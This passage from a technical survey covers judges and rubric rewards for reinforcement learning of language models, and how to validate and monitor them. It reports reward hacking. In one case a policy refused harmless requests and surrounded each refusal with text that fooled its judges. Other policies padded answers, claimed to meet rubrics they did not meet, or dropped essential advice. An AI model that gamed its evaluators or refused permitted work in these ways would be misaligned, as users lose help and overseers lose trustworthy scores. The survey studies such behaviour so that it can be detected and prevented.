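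The researchers then used the fine-tuned judges to train three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps. The table lists each judge's agreement with GPT-OSS-120B on fixed answers (Krippendorff's alpha) next to the scores GPT-OSS-120B gave the policies trained with that judge.

| Training judge | Alpha | GPT-OSS-120B's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | rose, then fell |
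| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.897 | rose, then fell |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning not learned from GPT-OSS-120B | 0.860 | rose, then fell |
| Qwen3-8B, brief reasoning (43 tokens on average) | 0.799 | showed severe reward hacking |
| Qwen3-8B, medium reasoning (200 tokens) | 0.860 | better, but below full reasoning |
| Qwen3-4B, full reasoning | 0.859 | kept rising |
| Qwen3-8B, full reasoning (982 tokens) | 0.893 | kept rising |

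Policies learned to exploit non-reasoning judges of every size. Using a larger judge raised the peak in the policies' scores but only delayed their decline. Adding rubrics written by GPT-OSS-120B gave the 14B judge the highest agreement on fixed answers (alpha) in the table, but policies trained against it still ended up reward hacking. The 4B judge with full reasoning had a lower alpha, and the scores of policies trained against it kept rising. Alpha therefore did not predict which judge policies would exploit.

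But the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge got higher scores without giving better answers. Liu and colleagues inspected roughly 100 of its outputs, and each one refused a harmless request and surrounded the refusal with text that misled the judge into giving high marks. The researchers rewrote GPT-OSS-120B's instructions several times to warn against this strategy, but it still gave the outputs high scores.

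The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge from outside the experiment. On the creative-writing part of the benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's outputs to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. That result placed the policy, an 8-billion-parameter model, above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3. Training against the reasoning judge had not stopped the reward hacking, since the policy's strategy earned undeserved high scores from the training judge, the reference judge and GPT-4.1.

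This result makes it less reassuring that GPT-OSS-120B was the judge that remained reliable in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs. In Liu and colleagues' runs, the rapid rise in scores began only after 700 to 1,000 steps, while Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge lasted fewer than 500. The step counts are not directly comparable because the two studies used different amounts of data per step, but a longer run might have uncovered a similar weakness.

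Rubric judges may resist this strategy better, because a refusal contains almost none of the facts that a detailed rubric requires. The policy would have to mislead the judge on each criterion. Liu and colleagues did not test separate verdicts on each criterion, since they gave their judges rubrics only as guidance for one overall score.

### What the 81% and 92% figures measure

Gupta and Joshi report that judges with 81% accuracy or lower made a policy worse than it was before training, while judges with 92% or higher improved it. These numbers come from a different task, so they may not be the right pass mark for a training judge here.

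In *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the judge sees a reasoning question, its correct answer and a model's solution, and decides whether the solution's final answer matches the correct one. The instructions tell the judge to ignore the working. The questions cover mathematics, logic and general reasoning, and the answers are numbers, expressions, multiple-choice options or short strings. People labelled the 2,000 solutions, half of which are correct.

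Yan and colleagues then used four of these judges to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO. The second column shows accuracy when the judge sees the correct answer, as it did in training, and the third shows accuracy without it.

| Judge | Accuracy with the correct answer | Accuracy without it | Effect on the policy, according to Gupta and Joshi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 61.0% | 55.4% | worse |
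| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 62.1% | worse |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 74.4% | better |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94.8% | not reported | better |

Yan and colleagues published the training results only as curves, and they write cautiously that weak judges "may even degrade" the policy. They tested no judge with an accuracy between 81% and 92%, so the experiment can't locate a threshold within that range.

The decline with Qwen3-1.7B is larger than its accuracy would suggest. Because half of the test solutions are correct, an accuracy of 81.1% gives a $J$ of 0.62. Under Rad and colleagues' model, a policy trained with such a judge would still improve, only more slowly, if the judge's errors were random. Either Qwen3-1.7B judged the policy's answers much less accurately than the test solutions, or it tended to accept particular kinds of wrong answer that the policy could learn to give.

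Other results show that the two figures do not carry over to rubrics. GPT-4o-mini scored 92.9% on VerifyBench, which would put it among the safe judges, yet it was the weak judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 94.0% on VerifyBench but agreed with their panel on only 62% of medical criteria. VerifyBench tests whether a judge can match a final answer to a known one, which is much easier than deciding whether a long reply meets a criterion.

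The lower figure isn't a reliable cutoff either. On science rubrics, the panel's score for the policy rose even though GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on only 76% of criteria. A judge with about 80% agreement can therefore make a policy worse on one task and somewhat better on another, depending on which mistakes the judge makes and whether the policy can exploit them.

### Does a better judge always train a better policy?

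Once judges are good enough, the choice between them may matter little. *QUBRIC* (2026) trained the same policy with each of three judges: a 32-billion-parameter model, the open-weight Qwen3-235B and a proprietary Claude Sonnet model. The resulting policies were similar in quality, and all were much better than the starting model. However, Sonnet rewarded longer answers, so the policy trained with it hit the length limit more often, and Qwen3-235B produced slightly fewer groups in which every answer passed or every answer failed.

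In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical and science rubrics with five proprietary and open-weight judges. The choice of judge alone made the policies' scores differ substantially. Training on a plain average of the judges' scores did not produce a better policy than training with the best single judge.

The rubrics may account for the difference. QUBRIC, which designed its questions and rubrics together, argues that a judge's reliability in applying a given rubric matters more than its broad ability. If the criteria leave little room for interpretation, a smaller judge can apply them almost as well as a larger one. Training policies with the same set of judges on both clear and vague rubrics would test this explanation directly, but no one has done this yet.

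Gupta and Joshi conclude that accuracy on fixed answers predicts the direction of training only coarsely. In one study they cite, a model far more accurate than a rule-based checker at matching mathematical answers improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. In another, a judge that worked from checklists was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard test but trained better policies. Among the small probes that Xie and colleagues tested, the most accurate one trained the worst policy. Gupta and Joshi also warn that several of the main results in this field, including those of Mahmoud and colleagues, come from a single training run or a single pairing of policy and judge.

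## Deciding whether a judge may supply rewards, and watching it during training

A test on fixed answers can show that a judge is unfit to supply rewards, but not that it will stay fit, because training changes the answers it grades. A developer therefore has to rule out bad judges before training and keep measuring the chosen one while the policy learns.

### Estimating the error rates

The developer samples answers from the policy itself, several to each question, and has people label them against the training rubrics. Suppose the labels show 300 met and 100 unmet criteria, and the judge accepts 285 of the met ones and 30 of the unmet ones. The true-positive rate is 0.95, the false-positive rate is 0.30 and $J$ is 0.65. The standard error of $J$ is

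$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95\times0.05}{300}+\frac{0.30\times0.70}{100}}\approx0.048$$

so the 95% interval runs from about 0.56 to 0.74. The 100 unmet criteria account for 93% of the variance. If related verdicts inflate the variance by a factor of 2.4, as in the earlier example, the interval widens to between 0.51 and 0.79.

The next table shows what different points in the narrower interval would mean, with the true-positive rate fixed at 0.95. The number of steps is $1/J$, as in Rad and colleagues' model. The last row uses the earlier pair of answers, one meeting six of eight criteria and the other five.

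| | J = 0.56 | J = 0.65 | J = 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Training steps needed, relative to a perfect judge | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Undeserved share of credit, if answers meet 25% of criteria | 55% | 49% | 40% |
| Chance that the better answer scores higher | 67% | 70% | 74% |

A developer who can run 1.7 times as many training steps as a perfect judge would require should accept this judge if $J$ is 0.65 and reject it if $J$ is 0.56. The sample is too small to distinguish these cases. The interval also contains 0.62, the rough estimate for GPT-4o-mini on medical answers, and a policy learned to exploit that judge's mistakes. Labelling 400 unmet criteria instead of 100 would narrow the interval to 0.60–0.70, which is enough to decide whether the judge fits the developer's budget.

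The overall figure can also hide a weak category. Suppose 25 of the 100 unmet criteria concern safety advice, and the judge wrongly accepts 15 of them. Its false-positive rate is then 60% on safety advice and 20% on everything else. If the true-positive rate is unchanged and the category has 75 met criteria, $J$ for safety advice is 0.35, with an interval from 0.15 to 0.55. Elsewhere $J$ is 0.75, so the safety criteria would have less than half as much influence on training as equally weighted criteria in other categories.

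Small validation samples leave most of this unresolved. *QUBRIC* reports 86% agreement between its reference judge and human annotators on 100 verdicts. The margin of error on that figure is about 7 points, and the margins on the two error rates must be wider.

### Why no agreement or F1 score can serve as a pass mark

Two judges with the same F1 score can make quite different mistakes. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges on whether cited web pages supported the claims in a long report. People reviewed the labels for all 624 pairs of claim and source. Only 18.4% of the claims were supported. The published F1 scores, kappas and share of supported claims imply the following approximate error rates.

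| Judge | F1 for "supported" | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.710 | 67% | 5% | 0.62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.708 | 81% | 11% | 0.70 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.649 | 53% | 2% | 0.51 |

A threshold of 0.70 would admit the first two judges and reject GPT-OSS-120B. A policy would learn fastest from Haiku's rewards if errors were random, but if the policy could learn to trigger false positives, Haiku would be the most exploitable judge and GPT-OSS-120B the least. The F1 intervals of all eight judges overlap, so which judges pass would also depend partly on chance.

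An agreement threshold works no better, because agreement changes with the share of criteria that responses meet, and VerifyBench's figures of 81% and 92% come from a much easier task.

### Tests that need no training, and a short trial

A developer can find out what a reward favours by editing answers and scoring them again. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) took an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, made one kind of change at a time and recorded how the rubric reward changed. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, so an answer could drop that advice, name one more item and still score higher. Recommending a needless high-risk test raised the reward by 0.3. A harmless paraphrase moved it by about 1 point, so the effects of deleting the advice and adding the test are no larger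 than noise.

Training confirmed the warning, as the policy's score on HealthBench's ordinary criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while its score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The edits test the judge and the rubric together, so a bad result doesn't show which one caused it.

The test set should also include worthless answers. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3-70B accepted single symbols and stock opening phrases as correct 80.6% of the time on average, compared with 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. Those judges were checking answers against a reference, so a rubric judge needs its own test with blank answers, refusals and answers that merely claim to satisfy every requirement.

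GRPO depends on differences within a group, so the judge should grade several labelled answers to each question. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) measures how far wrong verdicts change the direction of an update. With $A_i$ as the advantages from the judge's scores and $A_i^*$ as those from the correct verdicts, the cosine similarity is

$$\frac{\sum_i A_i A_i^*}{\sqrt{\sum_i A_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (A_i^*)^2}}$$

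If four answers deserve 0.80, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.20 and the judge gives them 0.80, 0.80, 0.50 and 0.50, the similarity is 0.71. If the judge gives all four the same score, the similarity is zero.

The last step is a short training run. Rao and Callison-Burch ran 50 steps on instruction-following rubrics for about $12 in judge calls. The average training score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 over three passes through the data, then fell in the next two. They also tried a second judge, GPT-5.4-mini, but gave it newly generated answers, so a difference in scores could have come from either the judge or the answers. Scoring the same saved answers with both judges avoids this problem.

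A trial of this length can reveal identical scores, rapidly growing answers or unreadable verdicts. It isn't enough to approve a judge for a long run, because the self-praise that Wang and colleagues planted took more than 450 steps to become a problem.

### When to reject a judge

No study has validated a complete acceptance procedure, but the evidence supports rejecting a judge in any of these cases:

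- The interval for $J$ includes zero, either overall or in a category that carries substantial weight.
- The judge gives credit to blank answers, refusals or bare claims of success.
- Padding an answer earns more than deleting its essential advice costs, and the problem remains after the developer repairs the rubric.
- Most groups receive identical scores even though the labels show real differences between the answers.
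- Unreadable output is common enough to change which answer in a group scores highest.
- During the trial, the judge's scores rise while a reference judge's scores for the same answers fall.

Having too few unmet labels is a reason to postpone the decision. A wide interval is weak evidence that the judge is good enough, even if it lies above zero.

### Watching the scores during training

During training, a reference judge from another model family should grade the policy's answers to a fixed set of held-out questions. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this every 20 steps in *Rubric Dropout*, while training Qwen3 policies with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Their reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, costs about 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini.

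Occasional grading keeps that cost manageable. Mahmoud and colleagues graded 300 answers every 25 steps, or about 5,700 in a full run, compared with roughly a million training answers. One reference judge at 20 times the price per answer would add about 11% to the judging bill.

In the ordinary medical run with an 8-billion-parameter policy, the HealthBench-Hard score given by Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score given by GPT-4o-mini kept climbing to 72%. Published figures for step 600 imply that GPT-4o-mini accepted 95% of the criteria that Sonnet accepted and 81% of those that Sonnet rejected, for a $J$ of only 0.14. The two judges' scores were already 29 points apart early in the run, so training didn't create the whole gap.

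People should therefore label new answers at intervals, especially when the two scores begin to diverge. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar change outside training. As the model writing the answers became stronger, the share of wrong answers that one judge caught fell from 68% to 17%.

A reasonable rule is to stop training when the reference score drops and does not recover over several checks while the training score keeps rising, then go back to the saved version with the best reference score. A single drop is not enough reason to stop, because it may be noise. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score fell from 0.379 to 0.360. If the change on each question had a standard deviation of 0.2, the margin of error with 300 questions would be about 0.023, which is larger than the drop.

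Both judges can also be fooled at once, so somebody has to read the answers. Wang and colleagues built an agent that compares early and late answers in a training log and tests its hypotheses by counting. It was given the answers and total scores but not the planted bias. It found the exploitation in all six affected runs and estimated when it began to within 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation missed three of the six. The comparison included only runs with exploitation, so it doesn't measure the false alarm rate.

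Three simple counts are worth tracking alongside the scores:

- **Length.** In their five-judge comparison, Liu and colleagues found that 97% of answers reached a limit of about 4,000 characters after training with GPT-OSS-120B, compared with about 4% before.
- **Claims of success.** *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a policy that increasingly stated that it had satisfied the rubric, even when the requested derivation was missing. The researchers regraded its answers with a judge that had to quote supporting text, and removed credit when the quotation was missing or was only a heading.
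- **Identical scores.** By step 600 of the same run, all eight answers received full credit in 41.2% of groups, so the rubric could no longer tell those answers apart.

### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning signal that doesn't require a second judge. It measures how much the policy's responses still change when the policy is given the rubric.

For each of 300 questions, the policy writes 10 answers with the rubric's criteria in its instructions. The researchers then calculate the average log-probability per token that the same policy assigns to each answer, once with the rubric in view ($\ell^{\text{rubric}}$) and once with only the question ($\ell^{\text{question}}$). With $N$ questions and $K$ answers to each, the self-internalization gap is

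$$\Delta = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i,j}\left[\ell^{\text{question}}_{ij}-\ell^{\text{rubric}}_{ij}\right]$$

The gap is normally negative, because an answer written to a rubric is less likely when the policy isn't shown that rubric. If the average is −0.85 without the rubric and −0.60 with it, the gap is −0.25. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric.

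In all four main runs, the gap tracked the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score peaking. With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing or reversed partway through, while the training judge's score was at or near its maximum at the end of the run. Across three policy sizes in the medical runs with the weak judge, stopping at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's score, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping at the training judge's peak.

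The gap could also close if the policy became worse at following the rubric it was shown. But in both runs with the weak judge, the panel's scores for answers written with the rubric stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science. Longer answers don't explain the result either, because answers grew most in the runs where the gap stopped closing.

This signal can't detect a bad rubric. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept closing even as judges without the rubric came to prefer the untrained model. The published tests also cover only Qwen2.5 policies, so the gap is better used alongside a reference judge than in place of one.

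### Rubric Dropout

Rubric Dropout, which Yang and colleagues introduced in August 2026, tries to stop a policy from relying on a few easily satisfied criteria. At each training step, it removes a random share of a rubric's criteria from the reward and always keeps at least three. If $m_k$ is 1 for a criterion that stays and 0 for one that goes, the reward is

$$R=\frac{\sum_k m_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

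All answers to a question are scored on the same subset of the rubric's criteria, so their scores remain comparable, and the next step draws a new subset. A stock layout that satisfies "well organized" earns credit only when the subset includes that criterion. The judge still grades the full rubric in one request, so the method requires no extra judging.

The researchers tracked Sonnet's score, the gap between the two judges, the share of criteria that only GPT-4o-mini accepted, and the full training reward. The table shows Sonnet's average score, in percent, over steps 400 to 600 on HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA, a test of research questions.

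| Policy | Medicine, no dropout | Medicine, 30% | Medicine, 50% | Science, no dropout | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout scored higher in 11 of 12 comparisons and tied in the other. For the 8B policy, removing half the criteria reduced the share that only GPT-4o-mini accepted from 40.4% to 37.2% in medicine and from 37.3% to 29.5% in science. The full training reward hardly changed. In medicine, removing 60% of the criteria made the policy slightly worse than it was without dropout.

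These results call for caution because most settings had only one run, and scores can vary between runs. With 50% dropout, the 4B medical policy scored 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in a second, which was no better than the run without dropout. Block Dropout, a variant that removes similarly worded criteria together, scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the published comparisons but 1.1 points lower in the earlier pair of 4B medical runs.

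Dropout also does little to make the judge more reliable on the answers it receives. For the 8B policy, GPT-4o-mini's false-positive rate at step 600 fell only from 81% to 79% in medicine and from 80% to 74% in science. Stopping at the right time had a larger effect. Without dropout, the 8B science policy peaked at 67.5%, about 10 points above the average late in training with dropout. On this evidence, using both is best, since the run with 50% dropout peaked higher, at 69.8%.

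### Matching other remedies to the error

A stronger judge gives fewer wrong verdicts, as Mahmoud and colleagues' runs showed, but doesn't fill gaps in the rubric. A second judge can help if training ignores the answers on which the two disagree. Liu and colleagues replaced the reward for each such answer with its group's average, which sets the answer's advantage to zero. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 as judges, this affected about 5% of answers, and the policy scored 0.347 on HealthBench, compared with 0.307 for plain averaging and 0.339 for the best single judge. Their best method, which also gives more weight to the more confident judge, reached 0.364, but GPT-4o-mini graded the HealthBench answers and had also helped to train the policy. On GPQA-Diamond, which has fixed answers, that method scored only slightly higher than the best single judge (0.412 versus 0.406).

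Gradient correction addresses random errors with known rates. One version replaces the reward $r$ with $(r-\text{FPR})/J$, the same adjustment as for a pass rate. GRPO's normalization would cancel both constants, so the correction must be applied after normalization. Gupta and Joshi report gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points with real mathematics checkers and up to 6.7 points with reward models. A related correction failed when the wrong labels followed the model's mistakes, and neither correction has been tested against false positives that a policy can trigger. With rubrics, a developer could in principle divide each criterion's weight by its $J$, but a $J$ of 0.2 would multiply the noise on that criterion by five.

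Occasional checks by a trusted source address errors that a policy can trigger, though the evidence comes from Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic tasks. Using a correct checker every tenth step let stalled policies keep improving. Preventing collapse required one every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger. Rubric grading has no perfect checker, and paying experts or a panel to grade half of a training run would remove most of the savings from a cheap judge.

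When a judge applies a rubric correctly but a bad answer still earns a reward, the rubric needs repair. In *RubricArmor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have one model write an answer that meets every criterion but contains a serious defect. For example, a rubric that asks only for the capital of France gives full marks to an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia. If an independent judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric until the answer loses credit. After up to seven rounds, the repaired rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt. Training with the repaired rubrics also produced the best policy in 13 of 15 comparisons.

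The scoring formula may also need to change, because a weighted sum lets easy points make up for a serious omission. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* groups related criteria and gives credit only when an answer meets all of them and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. This raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. Shortening the answers by 42% made almost no difference, which suggests that length was more a symptom of the problem than its cause.

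| Remedy | Error it addresses | Tested with rubric rewards? | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger judge | Wrong verdicts | Yes | Gaps in the rubric |
| Ignoring disputed answers | Errors that only one judge makes | Yes | Errors that both judges share |
| Rubric Dropout | Reliance on a few easy criteria | Yes | A high false-positive rate |
| Gradient correction | Random errors with known rates | No | Errors the policy can trigger |
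| Occasional trusted checks | Errors the policy can trigger | No | The trigger itself, and a high cost |
| Adding or clarifying criteria | Missing or vague requirements | Yes | Defects the search did not find |
| Grouping criteria | Easy points that hide an omission | Yes | Trade-offs between groups |

### What to report

Gupta and Joshi propose a protocol for reporting on training with imperfect checkers. For a rubric judge, the report should start with the exact model and version, the number of criteria per request, the output limit and the share of unreadable verdicts. It should also give the prompt and scoring formula, and separately name the judge used for the final evaluation.

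The protocol is to report both error rates, or $J$ with an interval, on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training. The four counts for each category of criterion should also be reported, along with the results of tests with worthless or misleading answers.

For the training run, the protocol calls for reporting a trusted score alongside the training reward, results for both the final and the best saved version of the model, and the variation between repeated runs. It also recommends testing more than one model family. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

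The protocol includes a baseline with random rewards because some policies improve without useful feedback. In one study in the survey, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Without the baseline, a developer might credit the judge with a gain that almost any reward would have produced.
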